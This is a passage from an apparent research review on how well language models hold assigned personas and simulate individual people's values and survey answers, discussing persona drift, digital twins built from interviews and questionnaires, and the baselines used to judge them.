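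*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of assigned characters. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers tested the model at ten points in each conversation.

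The characters' knowledge, style and personality scores all became less accurate over time, and more so when the user wanted practical help. Their personality scores moved towards those of the same model with no character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished a character's answers from the default ones. All the conversations fitted within the models' limits on text length, so the instruction was still in their input. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. Conversations this long are very rare in practice, though most of the decline that *Stick to your Role!* measured happened within 35 messages.

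Models can also drift away from their default assistant character. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects. The models stayed close to this character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

Both results make sense if a model infers its character from the whole conversation, as the inference account suggests. When a model playing Gandalf writes fifty recipes, each recipe is evidence that an assistant is speaking. In an interview about Gandalf's life, its replies are evidence that Gandalf is speaking, and the character lasted longer there. An emotional conversation contains little that only an assistant would write, so it gives the model little evidence that it is an assistant. On this view, the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length.

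Testing for drift can affect the conversation, since questions about a character can prompt the model to stay in character. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by asking the same questions in a separate call before every turn. Each call includes the conversation so far, but the answers are not added to that conversation. The study measures drift as the distance between numerical representations of the meaning of the new and original answers. For values, comparing ratings would probably be safer, because "I trust strangers" and "I don't trust strangers" can have similar representations.

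### Training a model to stay in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to train models not to drift from their personas when playing therapy patients, students and conversation partners. Without the training, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few kind words. The researchers measured whether each line fitted the persona's description, whether it contradicted an earlier line, and whether questions about the persona could still be answered correctly from the conversation.

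These measures could give very different results. When Llama-3.1-8B played a conversation partner, over 99% of its lines were consistent with everything it had said before, but only 62% fitted the character description in its prompt. A test that looks only for contradictions between lines would have missed that the model was consistently playing a different character.

The researchers then rewarded the model for each line that another language model judged to fit the description. This raised the share of fitting lines by 59% for conversation partners, 38% for patients and 21% for students, relative to the untrained model, and the share stayed high in longer conversations. The judge's score was both the reward and the main test, so the model may partly have learned to write lines that score well with the judge, although human raters also saw an improvement. People agreed with one another only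 about 70% of the time on what was consistent, so the human standard is also unclear.

*Point of Order* (2025) is closer to the case of Person A because its personas are real speakers at civic meetings. It measures how well simulated remarks can be matched to the right speaker. Training reduced the average change in this measure over a meeting from 0.128 to 0.080, and helped in 12 of 18 comparisons. Sometimes the speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, perhaps because the simulated transcript looked increasingly like the training data. But a speaker may be recognisable from a turn of phrase or a favourite subject, so the result is only indirect evidence about values.

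### From questionnaire answers to behaviour

Even perfectly stable questionnaire answers would be of limited use if the model's other behaviour didn't match them. *Stick to your Role!* therefore gave its simulated characters three practical decisions. The Tolkien characters chose how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and whether to steal a lost bag, return it or leave it with a bartender. The simulated real people planned how much time to spend on religious practice.

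Rank-order stability on these tasks was at most 0.16 for the bag, 0.31 for the coins and 0.68 for religion. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more coins, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave fewer. These links were in the expected direction but weak. The correlations were below 0.3, so a character's benevolence score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how many coins it gave.

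Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared questionnaires with how likely a model is to write particular replies. They calculated this probability for five possible replies to each of 104 real requests from users and advice columns. Earlier research had labelled the replies with values by asking 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking, then correlating these ratings with their questionnaire scores.

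Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, used to measure the default values of eight open models, ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the 40-item version and the probabilities the models assigned to replies was only 0.31. One reason may be that models can recognise what a questionnaire measures. They were good at identifying the value behind a questionnaire item but very poor at identifying the value behind a reply, so they could give consistent or socially desirable answers to the questionnaire without having a consistent tendency elsewhere.

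The researchers then assigned demographic personas and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means the ten values shifted in the same direction and proportions as in the real group, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact opposite.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
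| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | −0.68 |
| Male | 0.67 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Below university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The questionnaire shifts were mostly in the right direction but more than three times as large as the real differences, so the personas were exaggerated versions of their groups. The similarity scores for reply probabilities average almost exactly zero, and Song and colleagues describe the shifts as incoherent.

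Adding any persona may shift the replies in one common direction, and this shift may be large enough to hide the effects specific to each persona. If so, the scores for men and women would be about equal in size with opposite signs, because real men and women differ from the average in opposite directions. In the table, these scores are −0.59 and 0.62, and the pairs for politics and education show the same pattern. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one, instead of comparing each with no persona, would remove the common shift.

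The labels on the replies may also be unreliable. About 46 people rated each reply, and a label required a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction. With so few raters, a correlation that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, that would produce over 200 accidental labels, and only 284 replies in the dataset have a value label. If many labels are accidental, we would expect the reply probabilities to show little structure regardless of the models' tendencies. The study is good evidence that questionnaires exaggerate personas, but weaker evidence that personas have no sensible effect on what a model writes.

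*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values a model states with the values in advice it writes. For each of 4,941 personal dilemmas, GPT-4o first stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and another model identified the values in the text. The researchers repeated the test with three other models on about a tenth of the dilemmas. The score below measures how well the advice matched the stated values, with 1 as a perfect match.

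| | Immediate advice | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in every model except Gemini 3 Flash. In GPT-4o, power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that assistant training favours socially acceptable replies. But considering a value and then deciding against it is also a normal part of deliberation. The score counts any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a short, sensible reply that focuses on two values would score lower for omitting others the model had endorsed.

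These are default values, so the result doesn't show that reasoning would make a simulated Person A less accurate. In the earlier work on *ValueSim*, the method that best predicted people's survey answers included multi-step reasoning. A model may be able to work out A's answer on a questionnaire by reasoning and still write like an assistant when it speaks for A.

### People also vary with context

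All this arguably demands more of models than of people. The people in Moore and colleagues' study often answered related questions inconsistently. In the study of private chat logs discussed earlier, people expressed different values in different relationships and could describe the differences themselves. People's values also predict their behaviour imperfectly, so a weak correlation between benevolence and donations may be realistic. Abdulhai and colleagues accept that their training may penalise a persona for changing its mind for a good reason, as a patient in therapy might.

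Although the objection is right that a perfectly constant persona would be a poor imitation of a person, it is a weaker defence of the changes researchers observed. People have reasons to express different values to a parent and a colleague, but a chat about chess or a different order of answer options gives them little reason to rank tradition differently. Long conversations about unrelated topics also don't normally lead different people to share the same priorities.

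To decide which changes are realistic, researchers need data from the person being simulated. They could ask real people about their values after the same chats, or in their roles as parents and colleagues, and check whether each simulation changes when the person does, and in the same direction. A persona that never changed would fail this test, as would one that changed at random.

### What carries over to a profile inferred from examples

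None of these studies gave a model a private person's value statements and then tested the resulting profile after unrelated conversations, but some of their findings should still apply. Sensitivity to the wording and order of options comes from how a model processes a question, so it will affect the model's predictions of Person A's answers as much as its own answers. A single prediction for A under one wording is therefore weak evidence of what the model has inferred about A. Averaging predictions over several wordings and option orders would remove much of this noise.

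Drift matters less for prediction tests like the one by Jiang and colleagues, because each prompt is short and contains A's statements. It matters a great deal when the model has to speak as A in a long interview or a simulated society. We can't say whether A would drift faster than Gandalf. Fifty statements are a more specific guide than a name and make up more of the prompt, but the model has no stories about A to draw on. Repeating the statements during the conversation might help, for the same reason that interviews about a character slowed its drift.

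The tendency of characters to become alike is the most serious concern for individual profiles. As the strength of the majority baseline showed, usually only a small part of A's answers distinguishes A from other people. A small shift towards the model's default could therefore remove most of that difference while A's predicted answers still looked reasonable. To test for this, researchers could give the model statements from many real people, hold the same unrelated conversation with each simulated person, and then ask the held-out questions. If accuracy held up but the correlation between predicted and real differences fell, the simulations would be losing individual differences while still reflecting what people have in common.

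## Digital twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

The prompt for a digital twin contains a long interview or the answers to hundreds of questions, which is far more information than fifty statements. The two best-known results seem to contradict each other. At Stanford, simulations built from interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when they retook the survey. At Columbia, the answers of twins built from people's responses to 500 questions had an average correlation of only 0.2 with those people's actual answers.

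### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race, region and party. Each participant spoke for about two hours to an AI interviewer. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. It asked participants to tell their life story, then asked about family, work, neighbourhood and politics. The transcripts average 6,491 words. Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American life and opinion, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

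The first version of the study, from 2024, used GPT-4o. The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Claude Opus 5.5, which reads a participant's whole transcript before answering. This version adds simulations that read the participant's survey answers, except the answers being predicted, and simulations that read both the transcript and the survey answers. For comparison, one simulation receives only five facts (age, gender, race, party and political ideology), and another receives a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves.

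| Information in the prompt | GSS: exact matches | GSS: share of retest | Personality: share of retest | Games: share of retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.7% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

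The last three columns show the simulations' average results divided by the participants' own results after two weeks. For the GSS, this ratio is the normalised accuracy. For personality and the games, the results being divided are correlations across one person's five traits or five choices.

The widely quoted 85% comes from the first version, which tested GPT-4o on all 177 GSS questions. The researchers later checked every GSS question against the interview questions and removed 27 that were too similar. On the remaining 150, people matched 79.5% of their own answers and GPT-4o matched 65.6%, a normalised accuracy of 0.83. On this stricter test, Claude Opus 5.5 slightly exceeded the original 85%, scoring 0.87 with the interview alone and 0.91 with the survey answers as well.

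The first version's figure for random guessing, 27.03%, was too low. It is one divided by the average number of options, 3.70, which underestimates how much a guesser gains from questions with few options. If one question has two options and another has ten, the average is six, and one divided by six is 17%. A guesser would be right 30% of the time, the average of 50% and 10%. When the researchers simulated random guessing on the 150 questions, it matched 35.2% of answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.44.

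A more demanding baseline is to always predict the sample's most common answer. On 132 of the questions, this majority baseline was right 57.2% of the time, and people matched 78.8% of their own answers. The demographic simulation scored 58.6%, barely above the baseline. The simulation with the interview scored 68.2%, about halfway from the baseline to people's own consistency, and the one with both sources scored 71.8%, about two thirds of the way. This is strong evidence that a model can use what individuals report about themselves. On IndieValueCatalog, however, GPT-4o never beat the majority baseline.

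Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy by about 4 points whether the prompt contained five facts or a full interview, so the newer model doesn't seem to be better at using personal information. Some of the gain may come from less random answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer twice on 79% of questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 96%. When Park and colleagues corrected for this inconsistency, they could no longer distinguish the two models' performance on the GSS.

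### What the model takes from an interview

Park and colleagues tested whether long transcripts help only because they contain the answers. They had a model label whether each of 200 transcripts stated or implied the person's answer to each GSS question. The transcripts stated 10.5% of the answers and stated or implied 41.4%. On the remaining questions, simulations based on interviews were still about 5 points more accurate than those based on demographics.

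Values are mostly in this harder group. In their interviews, people stated or implied 70% of their answers about facts and behaviour, such as whether they have a supervisor at work, but only 24% of their answers about social and moral attitudes. They stated just 1% of the attitude answers outright. Interviews were more useful than survey answers for questions about work, religion, class and well-being. Survey answers were more useful for predicting attitudes, perhaps because someone's other opinions are a better guide to an opinion than their life story is.

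The model also needs much less than two hours of interview material. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the model kept about three quarters of its lead over the demographic simulation. If it were combining many small details about each person, its accuracy would probably have fallen more. The result fits the earlier example of dutiful and independent people, where the first few answers were enough to identify the type.

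Even so, the simulations capture more than a generic respondent's answers. Park and colleagues compared them with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on both interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. They also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 percentage points.

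### Where more information did not help

Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of people's choices in the games, which involved sharing money, trusting a stranger and contributing to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, all the simulations had average errors of 0.27 to 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Claude Opus 5.5 simulated people as more calculating than they were. In the trust game, participants sent 68% of their money, while their most detailed simulations sent 52%. In the common-pot game, participants contributed 74% and the simulations 56%.

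This matters for values because a profile should predict traits such as generosity and trust. Almost none of the transcripts contained anything from which the model could infer how the person would play. Participants may also describe their values sincerely but act differently when money is involved, so the self-reports may be part of the problem.

The experiments tested whether simulations react to a change in circumstances as people do, for example by blaming someone more for intentional harm. Simulations given both sources of information produced effects that were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones, compared with 8.2 times for demographic simulations. For four of the experiments, a researcher who chose a sample size from the interview simulations' results would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, when the real effects would require 21 to 145.

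The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effect sizes. After a correction to the figures for one experiment, the correlation was 0.68 for the GPT-4o interview simulations. It is 0.91 for the Claude Opus 5.5 interview simulations. With only five experiments, one result can change the correlation a lot, so neither figure is reliable.

Simulated people's attitudes also matched their political ideology more closely than real people's did. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the simulations with both sources. Across eight such measures of distortion, the richer information typically removed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people. The only measure that did not improve was how far behaviour in the games leaned towards maximising earnings.

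### Five hundred questions each

*Twin-2K-500* replaced the interview with questionnaires. It surveyed 2,058 Americans in four sessions totaling almost two and a half hours. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, well-known psychology experiments and decisions about buying products. The twins received most of these answers, but not those to 88 questions on the experiments and purchases, which participants answered again in the last session.

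GPT-4.1-mini's scaled accuracy on the held-out questions was 71.72%, or about 88% of people's retest consistency (the study's headline figure). Random answers scored 59.17%, or 72% of retest consistency, so the twins closed slightly more than half of the gap between random answers and a person's own repeated answers. The researchers tried a dozen variations in the model, format and instructions, and all scored between 68% and 72%. They did not compare any of these with predicting the average answer for everyone, which later did better than twins in Ahn and colleagues' recalculation.

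Sixteen of the held-out tasks were experiments with known results. The twins fully reproduced eight:

| | Tasks | Fully reproduced by people | Fully reproduced by twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between groups | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Patterns within each person's answers | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The twins failed to reproduce some human responses. In one task, people first see a high or low number and then estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number influences people's estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another task, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. The twins also misrepresented political opinion. About 45% of participants supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them.

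The twins were given hundreds of answers from people who lack perfect knowledge and often choose emotionally. Yet on these tasks the model's own knowledge and preferences had more influence than those answers. The comparison also favors the twins in one respect, because most of the experiments are famous and their results were probably in the model's training data.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

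In a harder test, Peng and colleagues invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies and gave the same questions to their twins. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, interest in a job, opinions on hiring algorithms and ratings of creative ideas. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main measures in advance, so they couldn't select the ones that made twins look good or bad.

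The twins ran on GPT-4.1 and received each person's full record. The study compared them with simulations that received less.

| Information in the prompt | Scaled accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

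Simulations given the full record were 0.002 more accurate than those given only demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full record raised the correlation more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197. A model with no personal information had a correlation of 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model could respond to those differences. Personal information therefore added 0.117, more than half of which came from the demographic facts.

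The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average, and their answers varied less than people's for 154 outcomes. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions with a socially desirable answer, both of which are common in surveys of values.

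Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, two Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on the *Twin-2K-500* answers. None did significantly better than the original GPT-4.1. Making GPT-4.1's answers less random raised the correlation to 0.232, the best result in the study. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on 10 million human choices in psychology experiments, was less accurate than GPT-4.1.

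### Five ways the twins differed from people

The paper's title calls twins "funhouse mirrors" because their errors followed patterns. Peng and colleagues looked for these patterns after seeing the overall results and identified five.

The twins were not individual enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from its human's by 0.252 on average, but from the answer of a model given no information about the person by only 0.175. The difference was even smaller, at 0.132, when the twin was compared with a simulation given only demographic facts, which the researchers take as evidence of stereotyping.

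These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because two simulations can agree by both leaving out the unpredictable part of human answers. Similarly, two weather forecasts for the same day usually resemble each other more than either resembles the actual weather, even if both are good, because the weather varies in ways neither can predict. The small gain in accuracy over demographics is better evidence that the twins made little use of the rest of the record.

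Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This bias may come from the model's training documents, but people's own consistency can vary between groups too. In the Stanford data, the accuracy of simulations given both interview and survey answers differed by 2.7 points between education groups and 2.6 between income groups. People's retest consistency differed by 3.5 and 3.9 points between the same groups, so the gaps in the simulations' accuracy were no larger than we would expect from people's own inconsistency.

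The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions, which the paper calls ideological bias. Compared with the answers of the people they modeled, they showed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. If the model shifts every twin's answers in these directions, the twin of a participant who distrusts both people and technology will be especially inaccurate.

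Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed, except when they seemed to follow a published finding. One study tested whether people stick with the default, the option that applies if they do nothing. Participants did so when choosing green energy but not when deciding about organ donation, while their twins did the opposite. Organ donation is the classic example of this effect and the green-energy version was newer, so the twins apparently reproduced what researchers had reported about people in general rather than how these participants behaved.

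### How high accuracy and low correlation go together

A correlation of 0.2 can raise accuracy only slightly, even if the model uses the information perfectly. Measure everything in units of the human standard deviation for one question. Let r be the correlation between twins and people, s the spread of the twins' answers, and b the gap between the two averages. Then:

average squared error = b² + 1 + s² − 2rs

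If the twins all give the human average, b and s are both 0 and the squared error is 1. With r = 0.2, the error is lowest when the spread s is also 0.2, which gives 1 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.96. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.98, so knowing something about each individual reduces it by only 2%. If the typical error was a quarter of the scale, accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 0.755.

The formula also fits the real results fairly well. It predicts that raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 reduces the typical error by at most about 1%, which would raise an accuracy of 0.746 to about 0.748, as Peng and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because they measured absolute errors and averaged over very different questions. But it suggests that the tiny improvement in accuracy and the clearer one in correlation are the same gain measured on two scales.

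The question about feeling a lack of control is the most striking example, because the full record raised the correlation more than fivefold while accuracy barely changed. The error, however, fell from 0.108 to 0.093, a reduction of 14%, and the formula allows a reduction of about 16% for that change in correlation. Accuracy seems almost unchanged because the demographic simulation was already close to most people's answers.

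An error in the twins' average answer can easily outweigh what they capture about individuals. The typical gap of 0.352 standard deviations adds about 0.12 to the squared error, three times what a correlation of 0.2 can remove. As with Model B in the earlier example, a small sample of human answers would correct most of that error.

The spread is harder to fix, because the right amount depends on the purpose. Suppose the twins varied as much as people but had a correlation of 0.2. Their squared error would be 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for predicting the average for everyone. To predict individuals as accurately as possible, twins must therefore vary less than people, unless their predictions are almost perfect. A researcher who wants a realistic population needs more variation and has to accept worse predictions for individuals.

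### Why the Stanford and Columbia results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the two kinds of correlation described at the start. Park and colleagues mainly report the one across a single person's answers, and Peng and colleagues the one across people. The Stanford data include both measures:

| | Across one person's answers | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, interview simulation | 0.83 | 0.56 |
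| Personality, people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Games, interview simulation | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Games, demographic simulation | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Games, people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The demographic simulation does better than the interview simulation on one measure of the games and worse on the other, the Columbia measure. Knowing which games lead most people to give large amounts helps only with the first measure, so the Columbia measure is more relevant to individual values.

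But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Stanford simulations also did well across people on the GSS. For questions with ordered answers, the interview simulation's answers had a correlation of 0.57 with people's own, compared with 0.76 when people retook the survey. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, so they are somewhat higher than ordinary correlations, but the gap from 0.197 is too large for that to be the main reason.

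The questions probably explain more. Many GSS questions cover matters that people discuss in a long interview about their lives, or closely resemble other questions in the survey. For example, someone's views on abortion in one situation are a good guide to their views in another. The Columbia twins had to predict reactions to news headlines, job advertisements and luxury goods from personality scores and reasoning tests. The games were similarly distant from the Stanford interviews, and on them the Stanford simulations' correlation across people was 0.11, lower than the Columbia average.

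HugAgent, a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, distinguishes more directly between familiar and new questions. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes interviews with 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model was 77.56% accurate at inferring their current beliefs but 68.61% accurate at predicting their responses to new hypothetical situations. People's own answers were 85.66% consistent after two weeks. Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions for the new situations, and one model became less accurate as the researchers added rounds of conversation.

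Conventional statistical models also predicted answers to the Columbia questions poorly. For each of 106 outcomes, Peng and colleagues trained one to predict people's answers from the same records, using other participants' answers to the same question. Even after training on 650 people, the models' average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.2 is therefore low in absolute terms but a fair share of what the statistical models could extract from the questionnaires. Better predictions may require different information about people as well as better models.

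The two research groups got similar results on this comparison. The Columbia twins matched the correlation of a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers to the question. On the GSS, a similar model needed answers from about 200 people to match the interview simulations. A language model that has never seen anyone answer the question can thus rank people about as well as a statistical model trained on a small survey, at least in these American samples. The Columbia twins' accuracy, however, only matched that of a model trained on about 75 people's answers, probably because errors in the twins' average answers lower their accuracy.

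Much of the remaining difference in tone comes from the choice of baseline. A normalised accuracy of 0.85 is less impressive beside the 0.71 scored by the same study's demographic simulation. An improvement of 0.002 could still reflect useful information about individuals, because scaled accuracy gives so much credit for near misses that such information would barely change it. Counting exact matches, as Park and colleagues do on the GSS, makes the benefit of personal information easier to see.

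Comparing the published scores can't fully separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of the questions, because the Stanford and Columbia groups studied different people. The Stanford simulations that used survey answers were as accurate on the GSS as those that used interviews, which suggests that the format of the record matters less than how closely it relates to the question. A direct test would be to give the Columbia participants the Stanford interview, then compare twins built from the interviews with twins built from the questionnaires on the same new questions.

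## Tests on later answers and on unusual people

Most of the predictions described so far were of answers people gave at about the same time as the answers in the prompt. A person's job, health and family usually stay the same over a few weeks, but after a year or more, some of the model's information will be out of date. To predict Person A's answers then, it has to rely on the parts of A's outlook that last.

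Unusual people are also a hard test, because guessing the typical answer fails for them. A good average score can hide complete failure with these people, for whom a personal profile matters most. Suppose ten people's scores on a five-point scale are one 1, eight 3s and one 5. Predicting 3 for everyone gives an average error of only 0.4 points, but an error of 2 points for each of the two people at the ends.

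### Dutch answers from 2023 onwards

The LISS panel is a random sample of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* built personas from panel members' answers before 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 used these personas to predict answers from 2023 on, and the paper compared the predictions with the same people's actual answers.

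The panel's core questionnaires repeat the same questions about health, family, work, religion, politics and values, while its other questionnaires are one-off surveys on particular topics. The researchers used answers to each kind to predict answers to the other, with 500 people per task. The personas used to predict core answers contained only the person's answers to one-off surveys, so the core questions were new as well as asked later.

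Some persona prompts contained only 34 background facts. Others also included a profile of up to 1,500 words that GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's past answers. The fullest prompts added the past answers most closely related to the new questions. For comparison, GPT-5.4 answered every question 500 times with no personal information.

| Exact matches on core questions | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
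|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Facts and profile | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Facts, profile and related past answers | 53.1% | 53.6% | 51.0% |

A person's survey history therefore added only 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points beyond the background facts, and at most 0.9 to 1.3 points on the one-off surveys. The people in the sample may also have been easier to predict than most, because the researchers chose those who had answered the most questions within each demographic group.

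The researchers left out a majority baseline because it isn't available for new questions. But the core questions are asked repeatedly, so the most common answer from an earlier year and each person's own earlier answer would both have been available in advance. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether 53.6% is better than giving everyone the most common answer, or how close it comes to the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers.

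Repeating an earlier answer can be a very strong baseline. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used simulated households to forecast the monthly index of American consumer confidence. Their forecasts correlated at 0.975 with the real index, but repeating the previous month's figure gave 0.967. For month-to-month changes, the simulation's correlation was 0.48. These are national figures, but the same distinction applies to Person A, whose level of trust next year is much easier to predict than whether it will rise or fall.

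### Matching the population without matching people

The LISS personas improved much more at matching how the whole sample answered. The researchers measured this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the shares of real and simulated people who chose each option and is 0 when the shares are identical. On the core questions, GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with the fullest prompt.

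This improvement says little about individuals. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no":

| Personas' answers | Distance from the real shares | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 0.40 | 60% |
| 80% "yes" and 20% "no", assigned at random | 0.16 | 56% |

The random answers are worse predictions for individuals but match the population much better. GPT-5.4 tends to give the same answer when it receives the same prompt 500 times. Prompts about 500 different people make its answers more varied, even if the details are irrelevant to the question. The small rise in exact matches is better evidence that the personas contained useful information about individuals.

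The study's other accuracy measure, weighted F1, has a similar weakness. It measures how well the personas identify the people who chose each option, averaged over the options. In the example, it would rise from 0.45 to 0.52 if the answers became random. The rise in GPT-5.4's score from 0.306 to 0.436 on the core questions could therefore come partly from more varied answers.

The researchers also checked whether the personas formed the same groups as the real people. They sorted the respondents into up to seven groups by how similar their answers were, did the same with the personas, and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often the groupings agree on whether a pair of people belongs together. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores 0.

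On the core questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt scored 0.011 or less. The other scored 0.133, but that estimate was very uncertain. Someone using the personas to find types of voter or customer would therefore have put people in groups almost unrelated to their real ones.

Scores on the one-off surveys were higher, between 0.044 and 0.316. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.067 on them with no information about any respondent, so the scores can't depend only on what the personas captured. One possible reason is that people answered different sets of questions, and the gaps in their records helped group the real and simulated respondents in the same way.

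### Common answers and rare ones

The LISS personas were most accurate on questions that most people answered alike and for people who usually gave common answers. To measure how unusual each person was, the researchers calculated the share of respondents who answered each question differently from that person, then averaged it over the person's questions. On the one-off surveys, they divided both people and questions into fifths. Gemini's F1 score was about 0.75 for the most typical people on the questions with the least disagreement, and it fell as people became less typical or disagreement increased.

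Accuracy differed little by sex, age group or type of household. The personas came closest to the real distribution of answers on family, religion, and politics and values, and did worst on personality and on social life and leisure. The good result for values applies to the population, not to individuals.

A model can look skilful at predicting typical people's answers without using any information about them. If 90% of people answer "yes" to each of ten questions, predicting "yes" every time is 100% accurate for someone who always agrees with the majority and 50% accurate for someone who agrees with it half the time. Because the LISS study defines typical people by how common their answers are, always predicting the majority answer would show much the same pattern. The informative answers are those where a person disagrees with the majority.

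Personal details can even make such answers harder to predict if a model draws the usual conclusion from them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 31 models' predictions with people's actual answers to one question about disliking change. The predictions had an average correlation of just 0.05 with those answers, but −0.72 with how relevant each person considered the changes to be, a detail given in the prompt. The models tended to predict that people who found the changes irrelevant would dislike change. One woman answered 4, but a model predicted 2 in 19 of 20 attempts. The study chose this single question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

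### Low and high scorers on a personality test

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked at people with low and high trait scores separately. They used posts by 125 Facebook users, averaging 867 words per person, and asked models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. They then compared the resulting Big Five scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the users' own. The method is still useful, but the results are weak evidence about current models because the study, published in November 2026, tested GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all at least two years old.

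The main baseline was a score drawn at random from the distribution in a large earlier survey. For Openness, this baseline was off by 0.68 points on average, while GPT-4 with a user's posts was off by 0.50. But Gemma and Llama were off by 0.47 without seeing any posts.

A random draw is also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 29% smaller than drawing a score at random from that curve. That would reduce the error from 0.68 to about 0.48, slightly below GPT-4's error with the posts.

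GPT-4's error also varied greatly between users:

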